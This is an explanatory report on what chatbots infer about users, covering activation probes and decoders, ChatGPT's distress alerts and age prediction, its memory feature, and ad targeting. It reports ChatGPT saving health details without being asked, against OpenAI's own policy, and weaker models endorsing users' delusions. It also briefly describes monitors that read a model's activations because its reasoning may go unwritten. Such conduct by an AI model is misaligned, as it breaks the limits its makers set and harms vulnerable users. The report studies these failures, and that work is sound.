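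The researchers used SynthSys to train a decoder, a copy of the chatbot with extra training in answering written questions about activations. They run a conversation through the original model, save the activations for the user's message, and insert them into the decoder in place of a row of dummy question marks. Then they add a question, such as what nationality the model has inferred for the user. They leave out the activations for the background instruction because the decoder could read the answer directly from them.

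The decoder was tested on six attributes left out of its training, including gender and age group. On most tests it did about as well as asking the model directly, or better, though asking directly was a strong baseline, especially with multiple-choice questions. The decoder did better mainly on gender, which models are more likely to avoid discussing. In the PRISM conversations, the decoder for the 8B model matched people's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time and beat a linear probe trained on people's actual gender.

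For the 70B model, the decoder identified gender correctly 47% of the time, compared with 26% or 6% for direct questions, depending on their format. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable. But 47% is a poor score when most people belong to one of two groups. The decoder's readings are still rough on real conversations, where the cues are subtle.

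In one of two tests of causation, the researchers adjusted the chatbot's activations in 20 small steps until the decoder's output changed, for example from "female" to "male", and then let the chatbot reply. With a decoder that read every layer, the replies usually changed to match. A decoder that read only one middle layer identified attributes about as well, but changing its output barely affected the chatbot's behaviour. Accurate readings therefore do not guarantee that a decoder has found what drives the replies, so anyone who relies on one needs to check it against behaviour.

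For the second test, they chose the edit without the decoder, by searching the 8B model for individual neurons that strongly influenced its answers about a user's country. They found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. Turning up the France neurons made the model more likely to write "France" in a made-up biography of the user, and the decoder's reading tracked this change fairly closely, even though its training had included no edits of this kind.

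Transluce has since pursued a more general version of the idea. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train such assistants directly to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, so nobody has to design a procedure for proposing and testing explanations.

### The words alone do about as well

Garg objects to the accuracy figures from the Harvard study. If a language model plays a wealthy retiree, the conversation might be so full of golf and grandchildren that anyone could guess the user's age from the text. So Garg trained a simple classifier to predict the user's attribute without any activations, using only counts of single words, pairs of words, and runs of two to four characters in the same conversations. Garg calls this classifier's accuracy the floor, because a probe has to beat it before the probe's score is evidence about the model.

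| Attribute | Chance | Reading probe | Steering probe | Wording alone | Wording alone, trained on GPT-3.5's users and tested on Llama-2-Chat's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 96% | 98% | 88% |
| Gender | 50% | 94% | 91% | 92% | 76% |
| Education | 33% | 96% | 93% | 97% | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 97% | 95% | 96% | 90% |

All four reading probes are within the margin of error of the floor, and all four steering probes are below it. The users' messages alone were as informative as the full conversations, so the cues came from what the role-played users wrote. The last column shows that some of these cues were unrelated to the attribute. The classifier did worse on users played by a different model, which suggests that it had partly learned GPT-3.5's habits when playing a teenager, for example.

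To compare probes across studies, Garg divides a probe's gain over the floor by the largest gain it could have made:

(probe − floor) / (1 − floor)

Some probes score very high on this measure. Garg also tested a probe that detects whether a statement is true. Its developers had trained it on statements comparing two numbers, and it then judged Spanish-English translations with 97% accuracy. A wording classifier with the same training got 49%, about chance, so the probe's score is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.94. For the Harvard probes, the wording classifiers' accuracy is already within two to eight percentage points of perfect. A one-point difference can therefore change the score a lot, so Garg relies on comparing the raw accuracies.

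Garg concludes that these accuracies neither establish nor refute a latent user model. The test was too easy, because a model that had inferred the user's attributes and a model that merely passed the words along could both support a probe with 98% accuracy on such conversations. To distinguish the two, researchers would need conversations in which the wording does not reveal the attribute. It would also help to train a probe on GPT-3.5's users and test it on Llama-2-Chat's, where wording alone predicts the attribute with 76% to 90% accuracy, but Garg reports no probe scores for that comparison.

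### Does the other evidence survive?

The steering results do not depend on how accurate the probes were. The Boston user typed the same question both times, so a difference in wording cannot explain why the flights disappeared. But steering shows only that a direction in the activations can change the output. That direction might represent a writing style or a topic instead of a fact about the user. When Neplenbroek and colleagues steered too strongly, the answers broke down into nothing but the group's name, so the vector was at least partly pushing the model to produce certain words. Strong steering can also put a model into states that no real conversation would produce.

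One way to address this is causal mediation analysis, which tests whether a cue affects the reply through the internal direction when the model replies normally. *What Kind of User Are You?*, the Harvard group's follow-up by Chen, Wu and colleagues, used this method on several open-weight chatbots. The results suggested that the user model helps determine their responses.

Viégas and Wattenberg had already asked whether their probe captured the user or only the user's words. They compared "I have a Rolls-Royce car" with "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car", and did the same with other brands, from Kia upwards. A classifier that adds up word counts gives "Rolls-Royce" the same weight whoever owns the car. If the probe's estimate of the user's wealth rises with the price of the user's own car but not with the price of someone else's, the activations must link the car to its owner.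 They count the result as a success for the user model. It would be good evidence against Garg's objection, but their talk gives no figures for the difference.

Neplenbroek and colleagues' readings are harder to explain by wording alone when the user has not stated an identity. Their probes were trained only on introductions like "I am a 16-year-old". A word counter trained on the same introductions would have no basis for connecting miso soup with Asian users, so the connection must come from the model. But the model may only associate the soup with Asia, without concluding anything about the user. The researchers also inserted the words "I think the race of this user is" before each reading, which may have led the model to make a guess it would not otherwise have made.

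I think the evidence for the Transluce decoder is the strongest. It read activations only from the user's question, and a question about calories reveals almost nothing about how often someone exercises, so the model must have carried that fact over from the earlier instruction. The edits to individual neurons then showed that the readings follow changes in the model's behaviour when the text stays fixed. But the instruction stated the attribute, so these results show more clearly that a model keeps and uses facts about its user than that it infers new ones. Choi and colleagues say that their tests cannot prove they have found the model's "true" representation of the user, which may not even be well defined.

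*It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) suggests that models may not rely on a single internal picture of the user. Van Koevering and Field rewrote 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One style used more of the features that linguists associate with women, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and "we" instead of "I", and the other used fewer. Across four models, the first style tended to get plainer replies, and GPT-4's were also less formal. Adding a man's or a woman's name had no such effect. If the models had first inferred the user's gender and then written to suit it, a name should have mattered too. One of the models does encode names and style in much the same place, so the two may share a mechanism. But a model can treat men and women differently just by reacting to how they write.

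There is fairly good evidence that models encode assumptions about users and that these assumptions affect replies. It is much less clear whether the assumptions form one coherent picture. Most of the tests involved small models and demographic traits, so they do not show whether a model would encode something like Ruth's crash.

### Who needs to see inside the model?

This debate may not matter much to someone who wants to profile users. If the cues are in the words, anyone who has the transcript can make the inference without access to the model. Word counts will not reach 98% on real conversations, because real people seldom write like a caricature of their age group. But an outsider can give the transcript to any capable language model, and Zaman and Garimella's results from real ChatGPT histories show how much can be inferred that way. A ban on reading activations would do little to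 protect Ruth from profiling while her messages were still stored.

Access to activations is more useful for finding out what the chatbot has assumed about the user. Suppose a man states his gender and then asks about clothing design. The transcript shows that he is a man, but a probe might show that the model is treating him as a woman. A provider could use that to find and correct biased replies. Probes also add little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. A provider could therefore run one on every message, to look for users in distress or for likely customers, without paying for a second model to read the conversation.

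By late 2026, Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate a model's activations into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that these tools have proved more tractable than complete explanations of neural networks, and that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from pursuing such explanations to safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

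These monitors look for misbehaviour by the model, not for facts about the user. Lindsey explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the output may miss problems. But the Transluce decoder shows the same type of tool can also answer questions about the user.

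## How do chatbots use such inferences to protect people, and does it work?

Providers use inferences about distress and age to make a chatbot's replies more careful, to point people to crisis services, and sometimes to alert a parent or friend. Tests suggest that the strongest models now reply fairly safely to people in distress. The alerts have a weaker record. In 2026, testers who posed as suicidal teenagers on new ChatGPT accounts did not trigger any. All these tests measured chatbot behavior, so they cannot show whether real users came to less harm.

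### Why providers look for distress

The main argument for protective inference is that risk often becomes visible only over several messages. A chatbot that judged every message separately could describe a dangerous dose to someone who had spent the previous evening telling it about their despair. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) applies this argument to violence as well as self-harm. Someone planning an attack may never mention the target, means and timing in a chat, so OpenAI keeps its criteria for contacting the police flexible.

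Some people disclose suicidal thoughts only to a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT before her death but kept them from her therapist, parents and best friend, any of whom might have stepped in had they known.

Lawsuits have added pressure. After the Californian teenager Adam Raine died by suicide in 2025, his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had repeatedly given him specific advice on how to kill himself. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death* connects the case to the parental controls that OpenAI released that September. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in a single week of October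 2026, on a range of grounds. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that in December bereaved families were still waiting to learn whether the company can be held legally responsible.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) puts that at more than a million people a week. OpenAI also estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, with some overlap between the groups. It warns that these estimates may change considerably, because such conversations are so rare that small differences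 in method have a big effect.

### Safety summaries

OpenAI announced its safety summaries in May 2026. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these notes, and ChatGPT can use them to interpret a later conversation that raises a serious safety concern. ChatGPT may then try to calm the situation, withhold details or suggest something safer.

OpenAI limits the notes to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, although it may try similar methods for biological and cyber risks. It says it uses the notes only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and they are not meant for personalisation. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped OpenAI decide when the model should write a note, how much earlier context to include and how long ChatGPT should consider the note.

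OpenAI has not published those criteria. It keeps the notes for "a limited time" but does not say how many days, or whether users can read, correct or delete them. Users also have no clear way to opt out. OpenAI uses safety context even when memory is off, and may use it in temporary chats, which otherwise do not create or update memories.

OpenAI tested the update on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations and counted how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. OpenAI reports only the improvements, not the rates before or after. The last column below gives the highest possible rate before the update, if the improvements are relative increases.

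| Test | Risk | Reported improvement | Highest possible rate before |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% |
| One long conversation | Harm to others | 16% | 86% |
| Several conversations | Suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% |
| Several conversations | Harm to others | 52% | 66% |

A 50% improvement could mean that ChatGPT's pass rate rose to an excellent 90% (from 60%) or to an alarming 15% (from 10%). Because the new rate can't exceed 100%, the earlier one was at most 67% (100 / 1.5), so ChatGPT failed at least a third of the long tests about suicide and self-harm before the update. If OpenAI meant percentage points, it failed at least half. These tests are much harder than ordinary use, so the failure rate among real users was probably lower. The gains within a single conversation presumably come from changes in how OpenAI trained ChatGPT, because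 safety summaries carry context between conversations.

OpenAI also had the notes themselves scored in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality average could mean that most notes contained a small slip or that a minority were badly wrong. If every note had scored either 5 or 1, about one in six would have scored 1. A wrong note could do lasting damage. If Ruth had been asking about her mother's despair and the note recorded it as her own, ChatGPT might treat her as suicidal for weeks, and she might never learn why.

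The notes seem to do little harm, at least in everyday chats. OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between replies written with and without them.

### Does telling a model to look for vulnerability help?

Detecting distress can help, but a model that notices it may still respond badly. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Delusion* with 4,200 simulated conversations between chatbots and users in growing distress. They based 30 fictional users on 40 reported cases in which a chatbot had reinforced someone's delusions. A language model played each user over 16 turns, starting with casual talk and ending with self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intent to harm others. Each user had two versions with the same distress, but only one held a delusion, such as believing that the AI was sentient or that they had received a spiritual revelation.

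Users' delusions affected the replies of the best models much less than those of the others. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 endorsed delusional content in fewer than 5% of their replies to deluded users. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open-weight models did so in 53% to 61%. In the final, most dangerous phase, OLMo 3 7B, one of the smaller models, directed the user towards help at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion, but in only 22% of those with one.

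The weaker models had detected the distress. When the researchers told each model to assess the user's distress before replying, it identified moderate distress in at least 88% of the final turns with a delusion, almost as often as in those without one. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that a model which keeps accepting the user's premises becomes less and less able to depart from them.

They then tried several instructions on the four open-weight models. When the user had no delusion, instructing the models to assess distress first cut the odds of a harmful reply to 0.36 times their usual level. When the user had a delusion, the odds were 2.69 times what that reduction would predict, so the benefit disappeared (0.36 × 2.69 ≈ 0.97). The only instruction that significantly reduced the endorsement of delusions was to check for delusional beliefs and then write a recommendation to itself on how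 to respond. Even with that instruction, the models intervened less often for users with delusions than for users without them.

This approach also needs a model that can recognise a delusion. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged one in 62% of the turns that had none, while OLMo missed 80% of the real ones. The wording of a request can also change such judgements. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui, 2026) presented small open-weight models with the same ambiguous worries in different framings, and found that the framing changed how much the models inferred from them.

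One instruction that Aquilina and colleagues tested has some bearing on safety summaries. When they had a model summarise the conversation before each reply, it directed users towards help less often and seemed to endorse delusions more, possibly because the summary repeated them. OpenAI's safety summaries are narrower and written by a specialised model, so they may avoid the problem. But a summary that records a user's false belief as fact could plausibly have a similar effect.

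The study used simulated users and turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so its percentages may not apply to real conversations. But OpenAI's own tests also found improvement in its newer models. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, its automated grader judged the October 2025 version of GPT-5 compliant with the company's guidelines 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the version released in August. On suicide and self-harm, the figure rose from 77% to 91%. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI often disagreed about what counts as a good reply, agreeing with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

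Safer replies can be colder. Claude Haiku 4.5 dismissed deluded users' feelings more than GPT-5.5 did, scoring 0.71 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2. A person who feels dismissed may switch to a more agreeable chatbot.

### Alerting another person

A better reply reaches only the user, who may ignore it. OpenAI has also been able to alert a teenager's parent since September 2025 and an adult's friend or relative since May 2026.

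Adults have to set this up in advance. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring finds that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message.

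The message says that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious concern, and asks the contact to check in. It includes no transcript or details. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* adds that reviewers will read the conversation for this purpose only after the user has received the warning. OpenAI's systems also flag conversations for possible violence, and trained staff assess them, but the company's account of that process mentions no advance warning. When the staff find an imminent and credible risk to others, they notify the police.

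Few people may know that Trusted Contact exists. When NPR's reporters tried ChatGPT in September 2026, neither a new user nor several existing ones had seen any mention of it. When the reporters asked the voice version about it, it at first suggested they were thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers, and said the feature did not yet work in voice conversations.

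Suicide prevention experts had mixed views of the feature. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University would ideally offer it to everyone before an emergency. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention charity, said people in her focus groups had asked for something similar so that they could choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and doubted that a bot could persuade them to involve someone. The feature may therefore work best for people who have already talked about their suicidal thoughts, and miss those who, like Rottenberg, have told no one.

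Parents can receive alerts only if they and their teenager have both agreed to link their accounts. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes a similar process of automated detection followed by human review. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless they have opted out. OpenAI acknowledges that some alerts will be false, but argues that risking a false alarm is better than staying silent. At launch, it was working out when to contact emergency services if it could not reach a parent.

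Other providers use different measures. Anthropic's crisis banner offers users help and leaves it to them to contact someone. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, introduced parental controls in March 2025, six months before OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

OpenAI's parental alerts performed badly in the best independent test of them. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of a special mode for teenagers in August 2026. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and that no parent received an alert. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026)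 describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and talked for 15 minutes about hurting herself. Another tester, in a half-hour conversation, wrote of making a plan to end her life. Some conversations lasted an hour.

The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s, although some protections worked, such as its refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. A year earlier, a director at Common Sense Media had called the parental controls a good starting point.

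A dozen accounts are too few to give a precise failure rate. All of them were also new, so a system that relies on longer patterns of use might do better on older accounts. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the automated detector missed the conversations or the reviewers dismissed them. But a 13-year-old who says outright that she is planning to kill herself should be an easy case, because it requires no inference from subtle clues.

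### Guessing who is under 18

Some protections rely on inferring age rather than distress. In August 2026, OpenAI began moving every user it detects as under 18 into ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and does not imply that the chatbot has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the prediction is based on conversation topics, hours of use, changes in usage over time and the user's stated age. It can also override a stated date of birth, which helps identify teenagers who lie when they sign up but means that adults who give their true age can still be classified as under 18.

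OpenAI said when planning the system that it would apply the teenage settings whenever it was unsure of a user's age. This choice extends those settings to more children, but also to more adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that more than a few adult subscribers ended up in the teenage version. OpenAI admits that the prediction is imperfect but gives no error rates, so nobody outside the company can tell how often the system mistakes children for adults or adults for children.

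An adult mistaken for a minor can correct the error by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age. A system meant to protect users therefore makes these adults choose between revealing more about themselves and accepting restrictions meant for a child.

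### How many flags would be wrong?

As with psychosis risk, most flags for suicidal planning could be wrong because the problem is rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a week, or 1,500 in a million. A hypothetical detector might catch 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clear 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Both rates are invented for illustration, because OpenAI has not published its detector's error rates.

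- Correct flags: 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350
- Missed people: 1,500 − 1,350 = 150
- False flags: 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985
- Share of flags that are correct: 1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

About seven people would be wrongly flagged for every one correctly flagged. OpenAI makes the same general point by comparing its task to testing for a rare disease, and says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of unsafe conversations.

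The result depends mostly on specificity. If the detector cleared 99.9% of the other users, it would produce about 1,000 false flags, and 57% of flags would be correct. OpenAI's detector may well be that good. For example, if the company had reached its estimate of 0.15% simply by counting flagged users, the detector could have wrongly flagged at most about 0.15% of people.

Human review further raises the share of correct alerts, but it also means more people are missed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and dismiss 95% of the false ones. Of the original 11,335 flags, 1,215 correct and about 500 false ones would remain, so 71% of the alerts would be correct. The number of people missed would rise from 150 to 285.

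Reviewing 11,335 flags per million users, at five minutes each, would take about 945 hours, or a week's work for 24 full-time staff. OpenAI describes its review teams as small. They handle alerts only for people with a linked parent or a trusted contact, but they would probably still need a detector that flags fewer people than this one. Raising the threshold for a flag would achieve this, but the system would also miss more people in danger.

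### The cost of each mistake

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. In the first example there are 7.4 false flags for every correct one, so acting on them does more good than harm only if the benefit to one person in danger is more than 7.4 times the harm to one person who is not. A gentler tone or a helpline number easily meets this condition. A police visit might not, since it could frighten or endanger the person it was meant to help.

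Other responses fall in between. If ChatGPT refused to answer Ruth's question about her tablets, she might take them together and risk a bleed. If it wrongly alerted her sister that Ruth had discussed suicide, her sister might keep worrying whatever Ruth told her. An alert is riskier for teenagers whose parents are part of the problem, because the parents could respond with anger instead of support. Leaving out the transcript keeps the details of the conversation private, but the alert still reveals the most sensitive inference.

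A person may die if a case is missed, but not every missed flag is a preventable death. Most people with suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, and an alert might arrive too late or go to someone who cannot help. To weigh missed cases against false alarms, OpenAI would need to know what happened to people after an alert and to similar people for whom no alert was sent. Its published results cover the quality of ChatGPT's replies and of the safety summaries, but not these outcomes.

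Even perfectly accurate alerts could do harm, because people may stop confiding in a chatbot that might tell someone. Rottenberg told ChatGPT things she would not tell her family. They might have learned in time that she was in danger if it had contacted them, but she might have told no one if she had expected it to.

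## What do chatbots remember about users, and can advertisers make use of it?

A chatbot can store what users confide long after the conversation ends. ChatGPT's memories mostly repeat what users wrote, including health details that OpenAI says ChatGPT should not store unless asked. In most countries where ChatGPT shows ads, OpenAI can use these memories to choose which ads a user sees, but it does not show the memories to advertisers. No public evidence shows that OpenAI targets ads using inferences it makes for safety, such as signs of suicidal thinking.

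### How ChatGPT writes a memory

ChatGPT manages its memory with a tool called "bio", a separate program that it can call while composing a reply. When a message contains something that may be useful later, the model writes a short note about the user and sends it to bio, which can also update or delete earlier notes. The service can then add the notes to the text that the model reads in later conversations. Users can ask ChatGPT to remember something, but the model can also store a note without being asked.

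*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT records of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, to find out what ChatGPT stores about its users. The participants had requested their data under the GDPR and donated it to research. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The records included the model's messages to the bio tool, so the researchers could match each memory to the user message just before it.

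Dash and colleagues found 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of the 80 people. In the conversations where ChatGPT saved anything, about one user message in 11 led to a memory. Only 84 of those messages (4%) contained a request such as "remember" or "save", so ChatGPT stored the other 96% without being asked. The true share may be slightly lower, because they list only English search terms, and the 60% of participants who lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain may have made requests in other languages.

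### What the memories contained

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the contents of the memories. It found personal data in 28% of them and special category data in 7%. Health was the most common kind of special category data, and 35% of participants had at least one memory about it.

OpenAI says ChatGPT should not store sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's behavior differed from this policy, and their data support that conclusion. About 144 of the 2,050 memories (7%) were sensitive, but users made only 84 requests to store anything. Even if all 84 requests had concerned sensitive information, ChatGPT would have stored about 60 sensitive memories without being asked.

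That calculation depends on GPT-4o's labels, which are not very reliable. On a sample of 100 English memories, two human annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time about personal and special category data, but with the model only 74% of the time. Dash and colleagues do not report agreement on special category data alone. If the model mislabelled one memory in ten, its mistakes could outnumber the 7% it flagged, so the true share could be much higher or lower. The records also predate OpenAI's January 2026 redesign of ChatGPT's memory, and the current system may store different things.

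More than half of the memories (52%) had psychological content, such as a note that the user feared failure, particularly in major career decisions. The model's labels matched the human ones more often here, 93% of the time. The 52% figure makes memory sound more intrusive than it usually is, because 73% of the psychological memories recorded desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals. About 150 memories recorded emotions.

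A few of the published examples would interest a salesperson. One user was lonely despite having friends and family, and wanted more companionship. Another relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they were short of money and could not easily see their doctors.

Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the memories were grounded in what the user wrote. This figure measures shared wording, so a memory could score well and still misrepresent the user. It also counts words from the user's earlier memories as part of their history. In a better test, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded that they like Nirvana. Some of the unsupported memories probably came from uploaded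 files, which GPT-4o had no access to.

Memory therefore contains much more of what users disclose than of what the chatbot infers about them. ChatGPT would be more likely to note that Ruth takes sertraline than that she was in a crash. Such notes are more accurate than guesses about her mental health would be, but they can be just as sensitive.

### What OpenAI's policy permits

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on ChatGPT's free plan and its low-cost Go plan. By August it had also launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads normally appear below a reply, with a label. A custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns, and the system runs an auction to choose an ad, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack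 Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). On its website for advertisers, OpenAI promotes the "richer context" that people share in ChatGPT.

Press reports disagree about whether ads draw on earlier conversations. Pogorelec's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI would not use past chats or memories for ads unless the user opted in. Intelligibberish's *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026) reported in February that ads did draw on past chats and that personalisation was on by default.

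When OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT, it said it matched them to past chats as well as to the current topic. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* confirms that the system may use memories and recent chats to select an ad if a user has both ad personalisation and memory switched on. OpenAI does not state there which setting is the default. Pogorelec may have been describing a country where personalised ads had not started.

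| Information that can influence an ad | Most countries with ads | European Economic Area and Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Yes | Yes |
| General location and language | Yes | Yes |
| Past chats and memory | Yes, if the user's settings allow it | No |
| Earlier responses to ads | Yes, if personalisation is on | No |
| Contact lists from advertisers | Yes | OpenAI tells advertisers to avoid them |

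The European Economic Area consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, so its exemption does not cover British users. OpenAI describes the restriction as initial, which suggests it may not last.

The advertising system also keeps its own profile of each user, which includes the ads they have viewed or clicked on and a list of topics used to choose future ads. Users can see and delete this information, and can turn personalisation off. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks.

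Advertisers can also use their own customer data to target ads. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* explains that a company can upload its customers' email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT accounts. If at least 25,000 users match, the company can show its ads only to them, or bid up to ten times its normal maximum to reach them. If fewer match, it can use the list only to exclude people from its ads. OpenAI does not tell the company who matched, and usually deletes the uploaded file within 24 hours.

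OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026) prohibit advertisers from uploading lists bought from data brokers, or data about health, financial distress and other sensitive matters. They also prohibit using the tools to infer sensitive facts about anyone. These rules are hard to enforce because a file of email addresses looks the same whether it came from a shoe shop or an addiction clinic.

### Sensitive conversations and health ads

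OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), last updated on 20 November, rules out ads in conversations about significant mental distress, or about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend. It also rules them out where someone is grieving, lonely, in serious financial trouble or emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. However, a passing mention of such a subject does not necessarily prevent an ad.

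OpenAI relaxed its rules on ads in health conversations during 2026. When it launched ads, it promised to keep them away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal or financial advice, but kept the ban for sensitive conversations. Search Engine Journal pointed out that this no longer matched the launch announcement.

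OpenAI has separate rules on who can advertise. In July, it updated its section on health advertisers to clarify which products and countries are eligible. By November, it was approving some American health advertisers case by case, in categories that include dietary supplements, medical devices, health insurance, hospitals and diagnostic tests. It generally prohibits healthcare ads in other countries. Since August, it has also allowed ads from licensed American lawyers, including personal injury lawyers.

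If Ruth lived in the United States, these rules could allow most of the ads that her conversations that week might prompt. A personal injury firm could advertise beside Monday's question about her route to work. Wednesday's comment about being awake at 4 a.m. might count as a passing mention, which would allow an ad for a sleep supplement. Saturday's question about ibuprofen and sertraline is harder to classify because it is a request for medical advice but also suggests that she has depression.

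A bigger gap concerns the ads people see after a sensitive conversation. The placement rules keep ads out of that conversation, but personalisation can draw on other conversations and on memory. OpenAI does not say in its FAQ or ad policy whether a memory about someone's health can influence an ad elsewhere. It says only that it uses "select signals", which could mean it filters such memories out. If it does not, Ruth might see no ads on Saturday, then see one on Sunday that ChatGPT chose partly because she takes sertraline. Over a third of the people in Dash and colleagues' study had a memory about health, so this gap could affect many users.

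### How other companies differ

Meta uses conversations with its assistant to choose ads in other apps. In October 2025 it announced that, from 16 December, what people discussed with Meta AI would help personalise posts and ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said it would not use topics such as health, religion or sexual orientation to show ads. The change initially excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea. OpenAI shows ads inside ChatGPT, so a user is more likely to see how an ad relates to the conversation.

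Google had extended ads in AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, to eleven more countries by December 2025, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). Google's policy *Health in personalized advertising* bars companies that promote treatments for depression, sleep apnoea and many other conditions from targeting people on their own customer lists, but lets them use audiences that Google has defined. This is a general advertising policy, not one for its Gemini chatbot. Google can enforce the restriction by looking at the ad, whereas OpenAI would have to know how an advertiser compiled its list.

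Anthropic has promised to keep ads out of Claude. Its commercials during the 2026 Super Bowl mocked the idea of ads in chatbots (Forrester, *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*), with the tagline "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." (Intelligibberish). The promise removes one reason to exploit a profile, but Anthropic still stores conversations and safety scores.

### What outsiders have documented

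In October 2026 the technology news site 404 Media bought two ads in ChatGPT to learn how the targeting works. Both warned users that ChatGPT was not private and linked to an article about contractors who read people's chats. In *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, Cox (2026) explains that advertisers can supply "context hints", which describe the conversations where an ad would be relevant. 404 Media asked for people discussing privacy, ChatGPT's privacy or current technology.

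The site also found that it could upload contact lists, but it used nobody's personal data in the test (Cox, 2026, *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email*). The test therefore shows that almost anyone can buy an ad aimed at a topic, but not how accurately OpenAI matches ads to people, whether by topic or from a list.

Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*, reports that SE Ranking, a search marketing company, tried 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and found that ChatGPT showed ads for 25% to 30% of the commercial queries. Google's conversational search, AI Mode, showed ads about as often.

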